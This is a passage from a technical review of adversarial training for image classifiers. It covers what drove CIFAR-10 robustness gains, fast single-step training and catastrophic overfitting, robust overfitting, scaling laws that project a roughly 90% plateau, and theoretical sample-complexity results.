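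Quality is the likely reason, and Bartoldson and colleagues tested this more directly. They ran one image generator with between 5 and 20 processing steps per picture to make sets of pictures ranging from crude to very realistic, then trained classifiers on each set. Classifiers trained on more realistic pictures reached a lower loss with the same amount of training compute.

The rest of Wang and colleagues' recipe, which Bartoldson and colleagues also followed, was old by then. It used ten-step PGD, the TRADES loss, weight averaging and the SiLU activation function.

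Peng and colleagues changed the architecture. With 50 million generated images, their modified network scored 71.07%, against 70.69% for the standard one. If large networks vary from run to run as much as the smaller one did in Gowal and colleagues' tests, chance could produce a difference almost that large between single models. A newer loss function brought a similarly small gain. RobustBench lists the 2024 entry *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* at 67.73% and Wang and colleagues' model at 67.31%. Both used the same network design and 20 million generated images.

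Debenedetti and colleagues ran the broadest controlled experiment on these choices. They trained 320 models with different losses, sizes, activation functions, numbers of attack steps and training lengths, with and without a million generated images. They then fitted a statistical model to predict robust accuracy from these settings, and found that the most useful predictors were generated data, the loss and the number of parameters. The choice of loss and the use of weight averaging made a large difference when there was no generated data. Adding generated data reduced their effect and made model size matter more.

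This disagrees somewhat with the table above, in which TRADES added a point with or without extra data. Gowal and colleagues compared the losses in one well-tuned setting, while Debenedetti and colleagues compared them in many, including training on weak one-step attacks. A better loss may partly make up for poor settings or scarce data, in which case it would help less once a developer has fixed both.

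### One idea followed by data and scale?

Many of these comparisons form a single sequence of models, from 44% to 71%. Each gain below is the difference between one model and the one before it.

| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain in points | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 44.0% | – | – |
| Early stopping and other training details | 50.8% | 6.8 | Refinement |
| TRADES loss | 51.9% | 1.1 | Conceptual advance |
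| 500,000 extra photographs | 59.5% | 7.5 | Added data |
| Weight averaging, SiLU, better use of photographs | 62.8% | 3.3 | Refinement |
| Seven times as many parameters | 65.9% | 3.1 | Added compute |
| 50 million generated images instead of photographs | 70.7% | 4.8 | Added compute |
| Modified architecture | 71.1% | 0.4 | Refinement |

Data and compute account for about 15 of the 27 points, refinements for 10 to 11, and the one new objective for 1. Real photographs don't need a generator, but training on them still takes compute, so it makes sense to group the two. The split is approximate because a different order of steps would change it, and because the models from different papers differ in more ways than the table shows.

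The path also starts after the most valuable idea, training on multi-step attacks, had taken effect. That idea raised robust accuracy from 0% to 44%, a larger gain than all later work combined, although it also needed a large network and several times the computation of ordinary training. The claim that one idea from 2017 was followed mainly by data and scale is therefore roughly right for CIFAR-10, but it leaves out the refinements, which produced more than a third of the later gain. Most of the refinements' contribution came from choosing how long to train and with what settings.

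The main objection, which is strongest for the photographs, is that using extra data was itself an idea. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that robust classifiers need far more examples than ordinary ones, and it was not obvious that unlabelled pictures from the web would work. Crediting all 7.5 points to that insight gives almost 9 points to ideas and 8 to compute, with refinements ahead of both. This seems too generous to ideas, because the insight would have been useless without half a million pictures, but no experiment can determine how to divide the credit between them.

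The objection is weaker for generated images. The 2021 papers introduced the idea of training on them, and on the WideResNet-70-16 network that idea can explain at most the 7 points gained from the first million images. By 2023 the same network had gained another 6.4 points from more and better images, with no new principle of adversarial training. Some of that gain did depend on new ideas about how to generate images, but other researchers had developed those for other purposes.

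The pattern also holds on CIFAR-100, a harder data set with 100 classes. Wang and colleagues' recipe leads RobustBench there too, but with a robust accuracy of only 42.67%. Gowal and colleagues reached 36.88% in 2020 with extra photographs and 30.03% without them.

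## Controlled experiments on images: cheaper adversarial training and overfitting

The leading CIFAR-10 classifiers train on multi-step attacks, which make each update to the network take several times more computation. From 2019 onwards, several groups looked for faster attacks that would produce the same robustness. Their work greatly reduced the computation needed for adversarial training. It also showed that robustness can collapse suddenly when the training attack is too weak, and decline slowly when training goes on for too long.

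### Counting the passes

To compute a gradient, a developer runs a batch of images forward through the network and then works backward from the loss, which together can be counted as one pass. Ordinary training takes one pass per update. An attack with K steps adds K more, because each step requires a new gradient for the pixels. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that K-step PGD training takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 11 passes per update with ten steps. Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of nine times as many FLOPs is lower, probably because an attack step can skip the gradients for the network's parameters.

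Mądry and colleagues' seven-step training took about four days on one Titan X graphics processor (GPU). On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, one team trained on 30-step attacks, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training and needed 128 GPUs.

### "Free" training

One backward pass can compute the gradients for both the parameters and the pixels. PGD training uses only one of these per pass, while Shafahi and colleagues use both. They run a pass on a batch of images with the current change δ added, then adjust the parameters to lower the loss and δ to raise it. The step for δ is the full budget, followed by the same projection as in PGD. They repeat this m times on the same batch before moving to the next, which starts with the last δ from the previous one. To keep total compute constant, they divide the number of epochs by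 m. The attack is slightly out of date because the parameters have changed by the time the network processes the new δ.

With eight repeats, a CIFAR-10 network reached 46.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD after 13 hours of training, about as long as ordinary training took. Mądry and colleagues' model reached 45.8% after 90 hours. Two repeats gave only 33.9%, and ten were no better than eight.

On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues reached 43% robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 in under 50 hours, using one machine with four P100 GPUs. At 4/255, two-step PGD reached 36.3% and free training 31.8%, but PGD took 3.5 times as long. Free training of a network with three times as many layers reached 36.0% and took about 2.4 times as long as free training of the original network. A developer could therefore get almost the same robustness as two-step PGD in less time by using free training on a larger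 network.

### A single step from a random start

*Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to FGSM, which Mądry and colleagues had found useless for training against PGD. The main change was to start each attack from a random point within the budget. The attack then takes one step of 1.25 times the budget, and any part of the perturbation that exceeds the budget is cut off. Each update needs two passes, one for the attack and one for the parameters. On CIFAR-10, 12 minutes of this training gave 46.1% accuracy against 50-step PGD, whereas training with FGSM from the original image gave zero.

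The time is short in large part because Wong and colleagues used techniques from ordinary training, namely half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which lets a network learn in fewer rounds. They tested all three methods with these techniques, the same small network and a single RTX 2080 Ti GPU, and measured how long each took to reach 45%. The total passes below are the product of the two columns before them.

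| Training method | Passes per update | Rounds, counting repeats | Total passes per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 8 | 10 | 80 | 17.5 |
| "Free", eight repeats | 1 | 80 | 80 | 17.4 |
| Single step, random start | 2 | 15 | 30 | 6.3 |

Training time was almost exactly proportional to the number of passes. Free training was no faster than PGD here because it needed eight times as many updates to reach the same result. On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs and free training took 52 hours, with robust accuracies of 43.4% and 43.3% at 2/255. Single-step training was faster partly because it started with smaller versions of the photographs.

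A network trained on a weak attack may only appear robust. Wong and colleagues tested for this using small MNIST networks, whose robustness a solver can calculate exactly. For perturbations of up to 0.1, the solver proved that the network trained with a single-step attack was robust on 96.8% of digits and the network trained with PGD on 96.7%.

Wong and colleagues' claim that single-step training is as effective as PGD training is harder to accept for CIFAR-10. It holds when their result is compared with Mądry and colleagues' original PGD figure. But when Wong and colleagues applied the newer training techniques to seven-step PGD, it reached 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, more than four points above their single-step result.

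### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also fail completely, with accuracy against PGD suddenly falling to zero even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 test images at a budget of 8/255. Around round 23 of FGSM training, accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero. At the same time, accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing only with FGSM would have missed the collapse.

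Catastrophic overfitting also happens on new images, so the network can't simply have memorised its training set. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe it as overfitting to the weaker attack.

FGSM finds the worst change only if the gradient's signs stay the same throughout the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with gradient alignment, the average of

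cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)),

where η is a random change within the budget. A value of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, and a value near 0 means that they are almost unrelated. Before the collapse the alignment was 0.95, and PGD's loss was never more than 5% above FGSM's. Within one round the alignment fell to 0.05.

Suppose the loss along the attack's direction is 0.5 at the original image, 2.0 halfway to the limit and 0.4 at the limit. FGSM jumps straight to the limit, where the loss is only 0.4, so training has nothing left to correct. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the peak. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw this pattern in real networks, where a small FGSM step fooled the collapsed network more often than a full step did.

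Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse even in a small network, with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small amounts of noise. When they set that filter to zero, the alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find any such filter in deep networks.

### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that random starts help because they expose the network to changes from the whole allowed range, whereas FGSM from the original image always makes the largest change allowed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by increasing every change found by PGD to the maximum. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety in the size of the changes was not essential.

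They argue instead that a random start simply makes the average change smaller, so that a linear approximation remains accurate. With a step of α = aε, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value is

ε · √(1/3 + a²/2 − a³/6).

For the recommended a = 1.25, the formula gives a change of about 0.89ε, or 7/255 at the usual budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained with an FGSM step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping they got 45.4%, against 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step. The formula also fits an earlier failure. Wong and colleagues' training collapsed at a = 2, where the change is exactly ε, so the random start no longer shortens it.

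Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, give a different explanation. They tested a network every ten batches instead of once per round, and found that robustness dropped suddenly even in a successful run. The network recovered within a few batches, too quickly for the drop to show up in the usual tests. They argue that the random start helps the attack find a damaging direction again after a collapse. To test this, they removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped. The network collapsed repeatedly but recovered each time.

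Both accounts could be true, since a smaller change could make collapses rarer and a varied attack could make recovery more likely. Li and colleagues saw fewer collapses with a random start than without one. Both experiments show that training can succeed without randomness. But the size of the change cannot be the whole explanation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but stopped cutting changes back to the budget, which makes them larger. Robust accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the largest budget they could use without a collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255.

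Lin's thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), links the collapse to abnormal training examples that work against the attack's objective, and to shortcuts that make a network look robust without making it so. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a new fast method, still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for testing whether methods overcome the collapse.

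### What the remedies cost

One remedy for overfitting that adds little compute is to test the network against PGD on a small batch and stop when robustness drops. Stopping early leaves the network undertrained. Wong and colleagues' plain FGSM run kept a robust accuracy of 38.9% this way, but its clean accuracy was 71%, compared with 85% for a full run. Using a shorter step or not clipping the perturbation to the budget adds no compute, but each works only over a limited range of budgets.

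Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss when gradient alignment is low. It prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 rounds. Because the penalty is computed from gradients, training has to differentiate twice, which makes it about three times slower than FGSM training. That is equivalent to roughly six passes per update, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD.

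Li and colleagues kept the random start and added brief switches to PGD. This let them train for longer. They then tried using PGD for the last few rounds. All the runs below used one RTX 2080 Ti and a larger network than Wong and colleagues used.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD throughout | 85.3% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| "Free", eight repeats | 85.9% | 46.1% | 6.0 |
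| Single step, random start | 85.2% | 46.4% | 1.4 |
| Single step, brief switches to PGD | 86.5% | 51.0% | 2.4 |
| The same, finishing with PGD | 85.9% | 55.1% | 4.0 |

The last method beat full PGD training by one point in a quarter of the time. Its advantage came partly from using half the budget in the single-step phase. The same change added only 0.4 points when Li and colleagues applied it to full PGD training on a smaller network. A strong attack seems to matter mainly near the end of training, when the network already resists weak attacks.

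Free training is still used despite its poor results here. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of how robust models help attackers, used it to train its robust models.

### Robust overfitting

PGD training rarely collapses, but it can slowly overfit. In ordinary training, developers usually run a network for as long as they can, because its accuracy on new images keeps improving or levels off. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that doing the same in adversarial training seriously reduces robustness, an effect they called robust overfitting. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, lowering the learning rate after 100 rounds and again after 150. Robust accuracy on test images rose to 56.8% just after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept improving.

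| Data set | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

Rice and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test images, which could inflate that score, but the effect is small. When they chose with 1,000 separate images instead, a smaller network scored 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the version that did best on the test images.

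This decline explains the early-stopping result that Gowal and colleagues cited. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% with the same network and attack when it was stopped at its best point. TRADES also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The claims for free and single-step training probably also benefited from comparison with an overtrained network, since both took Mądry and colleagues' model as the standard to match.

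Rice and colleagues found that extra compute helped when it was used to train networks with more parameters, but did harm when it was used for more rounds over the same images. They trained networks of increasing width and found a large gap between the best and final versions at every width, but the best version kept improving as the networks got wider.

The two kinds of overfitting appear distinct. GradAlign prevented the sudden collapse, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion still saw a slight decline on test images when they trained for more than 30 rounds. Lin nevertheless argues that in both failures, as in ordinary overfitting, the model tends to memorise particular training patterns too strongly.

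### Explanations and remedies for robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues found that the standard remedies for ordinary overfitting helped little. They tried penalising large parameters, hiding part of each picture (cutout) and blending pairs of pictures (mixup). Networks trained to the end with these remedies scored between 44.8% and 51.2%, while early stopping alone gave 53.1%. Adding 500,000 unlabelled pictures and stopping at the best point gave 59.8%. No other remedy they tried improved significantly on early stopping.

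*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) offers an explanation based on features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, are evidence for both cars and trucks. They help a network under attack tell a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for "truck". The usual label for a car gives "truck" a probability of zero, so the network can reduce its training loss further by ignoring wheels and relying on features unique to cars. It then has fewer features to use when someone attacks a new picture.

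To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated which features contributed to each class's score and added up the similarities between classes. On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, this total fell from 25.6 when the network was most robust to 9.0 at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. At a budget of 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the total hardly changed. After a catastrophic collapse, it was 2.1.

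They also proved a version of the argument for a simple linear model with three classes. Above a certain budget, adversarial training gives the shared features a weight of zero, even though a positive weight would make the model more likely to classify correctly under attack. The measurements on real networks are less conclusive because they only show shared features and robustness declining together, and something else could cause both declines. Label noise is an older, related explanation. An attack can make a picture look somewhat more like another class while its training label stays the same, so a network that fits the labels perfectly learns partly wrong answers.

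Either explanation would account for the success of adversarial distillation, in which a network learns partly from the probabilities that a teacher network assigns. Its loss on an attacked image is

(1 − λ) · L(f(x + δ), y) + λ · D(f(x + δ), g(x + δ)),

where g is the teacher, D measures the difference between the two networks' predictions and λ sets the teacher's influence. A teacher might call a car 90% "car" and 8% "truck", so the student has less reason to ignore the wheels. Wei and colleagues cite a rise in robust accuracy from 41% to 48% with such labels. In their own experiment, distillation kept the use of shared features nearly constant between the best version and the last. The developer has to train the teacher first, though, which can cost as much as training the student.

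Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, attacks the parameters as well as the images:

min over θ of max over ν and δ of L(f(x + δ; θ + ν), y).

Here ν is a small change to the parameters, limited in proportion to their size. The developer finds a ν that raises the loss, computes the update with ν added, and then removes it. This favours parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss, and such parameters tend to work better on new images. If finding ν takes one pass, ten-step training goes from 11 passes per update to 12. Lin uses a related method to break up the shortcuts behind catastrophic overfitting. Weight averaging also smooths the late stages of training.

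### Lower prices, much the same ceiling

Mądry and colleagues' training code took 4,966 minutes on Wong and colleagues' GPU, while single-step training reached a similar accuracy in 6.3 minutes, 783 times faster. Most of this speedup came from refinement, much of it borrowed from ordinary training, and little came from the single-step attack. A better learning-rate schedule, half-precision arithmetic, a smaller network and stopping at 45% accuracy cut the time for seven-step PGD to 17.5 minutes, a 284-fold reduction. Training needed about a twentieth as many rounds, and each round was about 14 times faster. Replacing PGD with a single step then cut the time by a further factor of 2.8.

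All of these methods reduced the compute needed for robust accuracy far more than they raised the accuracy itself. Li and colleagues' best combination gained one point over well-tuned PGD, while Rice and colleagues gained more than six with half a million extra images. The savings in compute could in principle raise robust accuracy indirectly by allowing larger networks, as they did on ImageNet in 2019. But the developers of the record CIFAR-10 models of 2023 and 2024 still trained on ten-step PGD, evidently preferring to use the extra compute for a stronger attack.

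Robust overfitting also limits the benefit of more computation. In a 200-round run by Wei and colleagues, the network was most robust after round 108, and the remaining rounds, nearly half the computation, made it less robust. Extra rounds can help again when the network has new images to learn from, which is one reason the record models combine generated data with long training.

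## Scaling studies on images: how far more compute goes

In 2023 and 2024, two groups measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows with compute and extrapolated the curves. Both concluded that compute alone could not make a classifier fully robust. Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

### A power law with a very small exponent

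The 320 models that Debenedetti and colleagues trained spanned about two orders of magnitude in compute. They divided this range into 19 bins, kept the model with the best AutoAttack score in each bin, and fitted

robust accuracy = C · FLOPs^α.

The exponent α was 0.01, so ten times as much compute multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023. That would take a model from 60% to 61.4%. Electricity costs grew almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95.

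Debenedetti and colleagues contrast this with ordinary training, where performance improves much faster as compute grows. They took that comparison from earlier research and did not run a matched experiment with ordinary networks. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because ordinary training has nearly solved CIFAR-10 with far less compute.

The scaling law forecasts poorly. The best model from Debenedetti and colleagues scored 60.14%, and with an exponent of 0.01 it would take about ten million times the compute to reach the 70.69% that Wang and colleagues had already reported in 2023. Even an exponent of 0.015, about the largest that would round to 0.01, implies tens of thousands of times the compute. Wang and colleagues had trained the largest of the same networks for only five times as many rounds, but they used 50 million generated images, while Debenedetti and colleagues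 used at most one million. The law therefore describes how much more compute helps when training data is limited.

They also failed to reproduce a leading result. Using the same network size, loss and number of generated images as a 2021 recipe by Gowal and colleagues, they got 59.92%, while the original paper reported 63.58%. They had written their own training code and checked it carefully against the published code. They suspect that the top methods depend on small details of the setup, but an error they missed could also explain the shortfall. The gap of 3.7 points is larger than the gain their law predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

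### Model size, data size and data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues included image quality in their scaling law. They made 238 training runs, which took more than 10²² FLOPs. They fitted the law using eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters and between 5 and 100 million generated images. Each network saw nearly all of its images only once. They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A perfect match gives 0, and their seven sets of images ranged from 1.65 to 35.5.

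Their main formula, slightly rearranged, is

L = A/N^α + B·(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E·(1 + FID)^ε,

where L is the TRADES loss on test images, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. A larger network reduces the term in N, and more images reduce the term in D. Neither affects the last term, which only better images can lower.

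For a network with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images with an FID of about 1.7, the three terms are roughly 0.06, 0.07 and 0.56. A larger network or more images of the same quality therefore can't remove about four-fifths of the remaining loss.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between network size (N) and data set size (D). Adversarial training of these networks takes about 7,822·N·D FLOPs, compared with 6·N·D for a language model, because an image network reuses each parameter at many positions in the picture and training has to attack every image first. The best N grows as FLOPs^0.48 and the best D as FLOPs^0.52, so developers should enlarge the network and the data set at nearly the same rate, much as DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended for language models in 2022. When the images are crude, more of the compute should go to the network.

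### What produced the 74% record

By this rule, Wang and colleagues had trained too large a network on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues surpassed that record with 20% fewer training FLOPs. They then trained a network of the size their formulas recommended for the full amount of compute, and a larger one with much more compute. The FLOPs and the middle figure for images in the table below come from the constraint above.

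| | Wang and colleagues | Same compute, divided better | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 267 million | 79 million | 366 million |
| Images processed | 100 million | about 340 million | 500 million |
| Training FLOPs | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Robust accuracy | 70.69% | 71.59% | 73.71% |

Dividing compute better added 0.9 points, and using nearly seven times as much compute added another 2.1. On this reading, the better division produced 30% of the gain and the extra compute 70%.

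The share for refinement is probably too high, because the images also changed. The new runs used three generators and up to 300 million different images, whereas Wang and colleagues used one generator and 50 million. Putting the first two configurations into the formula with the same image quality gives a gain of only about 0.4 points. The rest may be due to better images or to chance, since scores vary a little from run to run. The better division of compute would then account for between an eighth and a third of the three points. Nobody has trained the oversized network with seven times the compute, so it is unknown how the two causes interact.

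### The plateau and the cost of reaching it

To find the limit, suppose that the generated images are perfect and that N and D grow without end. Only E remains, and the loss is 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues converted losses to accuracies with a straight line fitted to their trained models:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L.

This gives 90%. The same calculation with the best generator they had, at an FID of 1.65, gives about 84%.

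Getting close to 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with perfect images. That is some 700 million times the compute of the record model, and would take 25,000 data-centre chips from 2024 about 3,000 years. According to the formula, the best use of that compute would be to train a network of about three trillion parameters on some 45 trillion images, each 32 pixels square.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

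Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test itself was partly responsible for the plateau. A budget of 8/255 is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged, but on such small images an attack can sometimes change a horse so much that people see a dog. So they asked three members of their own team and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their record-setting model.

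The three people got about 64% right on average. If they also classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

The team then counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most raters agreed on a wrong label. The rest showed no clear object. The figure of about a tenth comes from the average rater's errors and is somewhat too high as an estimate of how many images the attack spoiled, because the raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unattacked originals.

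Leaving out the invalid images raises the record model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points. Invalid images can explain why a perfect score is impossible, but not why networks do worse than people.

The study was small, and its attack targeted the network, not the raters, so we cannot tell from it how well people would do against images designed to fool them. The human figure may also change as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues in which attacks computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks computed on ordinary ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also found a training image that PGD had made ambiguous, which fits the suggestion that wrong labels contribute to robust overfitting.

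### How far to trust the extrapolation

The formula predicts well near the data it was fitted to. For the record model, which used more than five times the compute of any run in the fit, it predicts a robust accuracy of 73.5% against 40-step PGD. Scores against that attack are usually about a point higher than against AutoAttack, so the model's actual accuracy against PGD was probably close to 74.7%. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on two image sets not used in the fit.

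The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs is much less certain. The fitted runs covered about a thousandfold range of compute, and the estimate is more than a billion times the compute of the largest run. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted two other formulas. At 10²⁵ FLOPs with one of the better generators, the three formulas predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63, which the straight line converts to robust accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic formula is a plain power law with no minimum loss, so the plateau depends partly on the decision to include one. The other alternative formula puts the limit for perfect images at 87%.

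The agreement between the plateau and the human score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The two numbers measure different things, and small changes in the assumptions could move either by several points. It seems safe to conclude that this recipe would need an impractical increase in compute to match people, but the exact level of the plateau is a guess.

All these laws describe WideResNets. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a robust accuracy of about 75% with a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other. Counting repeats, the transformer processed about as many images as Bartoldson and colleagues' record model, but they came from only 50 million different generated pictures of slightly lower quality. RobustBench did not list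 the result in April 2026.

The transformer needed about one and a half times as many FLOPs as the network it is compared with, judging by the operation counts for smaller versions of both. Bartoldson and colleagues' models gained about 2.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the extra compute would explain around 0.4 of the 1.2 points between the two records. The architecture may well have added the rest. A smaller transformer gives clearer evidence of the architecture's effect, because it scored 71.31% after the same number of rounds as Wang and colleagues' network, with just over half the operations per image. Wu and colleagues also changed the optimizer, but that raised a WideResNet's score by only 0.1 points.

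The transformers gained from scale as well. A larger network added 0.9 points to the small transformer's score, and training for three times as many rounds added 1.2. Training the larger network for five times as many rounds added 3.7. A larger network and longer training therefore seem to help more together than separately, but some or all of the extra gain may come from training for five times as many rounds instead of three.

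### More images or more passes over the same ones

In the runs behind Bartoldson and colleagues' laws, networks that processed more images also saw more distinct ones. Prach and Lampert (2024) separated the effects of compute and data in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept compute constant by increasing the number of training rounds in proportion as they cut the data. Each doubling of the data raised robust accuracy by about five points. Adding compute without data helped much less, and the gains shrank as compute grew.

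Unlike the networks above, Prach and Lampert's have a mathematical limit on each layer, so the output can never change by more than the input does. This guarantees resistance to every attack within the budget, which they measured as the total (Euclidean) change to the image. The five points are also specific to small data sets. In Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, going from 100 to 200 million good-quality images adds only about 1.2 points.

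Prach and Lampert also checked whether their networks were too small. One network fitted the training images almost perfectly, with guaranteed robustness even to much larger perturbations, yet did far worse on new images, so size was not the obstacle for the amount of data available. They found a likely reason: a robust classifier cannot rely on faint signals, because an attacker can overwrite them, so it has to learn from patterns that require more examples. An ordinary network can use those faint signals. When they removed the 512 strongest patterns of variation from CIFAR-10, an ordinary network trained on the remaining 2% or so of the variance still reached about 85% accuracy.

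Generated images can supply some of those examples. *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024) reports that they greatly improve defences with guarantees, but that these defences scale differently from adversarial training.

### ImageNet and vision-language models

Scale brought a larger jump on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) introduced AdvXL, which trains a billion-parameter network on about a billion images. Its robust accuracy was 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous best. AdvXL trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, yet it also beat the previous records by 14.2 and 12.9 points against attacks limited by two other measures of the size of a change. It increased model size and data together and used a two-stage schedule to save compute, so the 11.4-point gain does not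 show how much each of these contributed.

Generated images had helped little on ImageNet until Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used them to reach 71.54% in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*. As they scaled up, the training loss began to oscillate and the networks overfitted, so they also had to change the training strategy. Their result is half a point above AdvXL, a small gain after the earlier jump of 11 points, but two results are too few to show that gains are levelling off.

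*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which compares 36 vision models, reports a more optimistic trend. The average attack success rate, here the share of altered images that fool a model, falls by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the alterations are random noise, geometric masks, pasted objects and ordinary image corruption, and nobody optimised them against the model being tested, so the rate measures how well a model handles unusual images. Mądry and colleagues had already found that larger networks without adversarial training resist only weak attacks, so the trend cannot be extended to strong attacks such as PGD or AutoAttack. The models also differ in their training data, so it is hard to attribute the trend to size alone.

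Many vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, process the pictures with CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the web. Earlier attempts to make CLIP robust added a short period of adversarial training on ImageNet after its original training. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that this greatly reduces performance on ordinary images. Its method instead uses adversarial training from the start of CLIP's training, at web scale. The resulting network keeps most of CLIP's ability to recognise categories it was never explicitly trained to recognise, and chatbots that use it to process images also become more robust. However, the method requires an attack on every batch of a very large training run, so it uses far more compute than the brief fine-tuning it is compared with.

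## Theory: what proofs say about the cost of robustness

The scaling curves for images flatten at an estimated score of 90%, but they cannot show whether the limit comes from the training method or the problem itself. Proofs can answer this question for simplified problems, and they have shown that robustness can require more data, larger models, lower clean accuracy, or more computation than anyone could perform.

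### More examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem with two classes. Each image is its class's average image plus random noise, and the two averages are exact opposites.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, the class averages are +1 or −1 at each pixel, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The class is almost impossible to tell from one pixel but clear from all of them together. A simple classifier reverses the signs of the training images from the second class, averages them with those from the first, and uses the result as its weights. For a perturbation budget of 0.5, its accuracies are as follows.

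| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | about 0% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | about 57% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

After one training image, the weights are mostly noise. The noise in a new image is unrelated to the errors in the weights, so these errors largely cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can push every pixel in the harmful direction so that the errors add up.

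Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other method does much better. They let the noise grow in proportion to d^(1/4), where d is the number of pixels, so that one image is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number of images needed for robustness then lies between

c·ε²·√d / log d and c′·ε²·√d,

where c and c′ are constants. Below the lower limit, every learning method has an expected robust accuracy of about 50% at most, no better than always giving the same answer. With so few images, even the best estimate of the class average is smaller than ε at every pixel. The attacker can cancel it out, which makes the two classes look alike. Extra computation cannot help, because the training images don't contain the missing information.

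The result depends heavily on the kind of data. If every pixel is either +1 or −1, a classifier can round each pixel to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1. With this rounding, one training image is again enough. A fixed layer similar to rounding made networks much more robust on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Prior knowledge about images could also reduce the number of examples needed.

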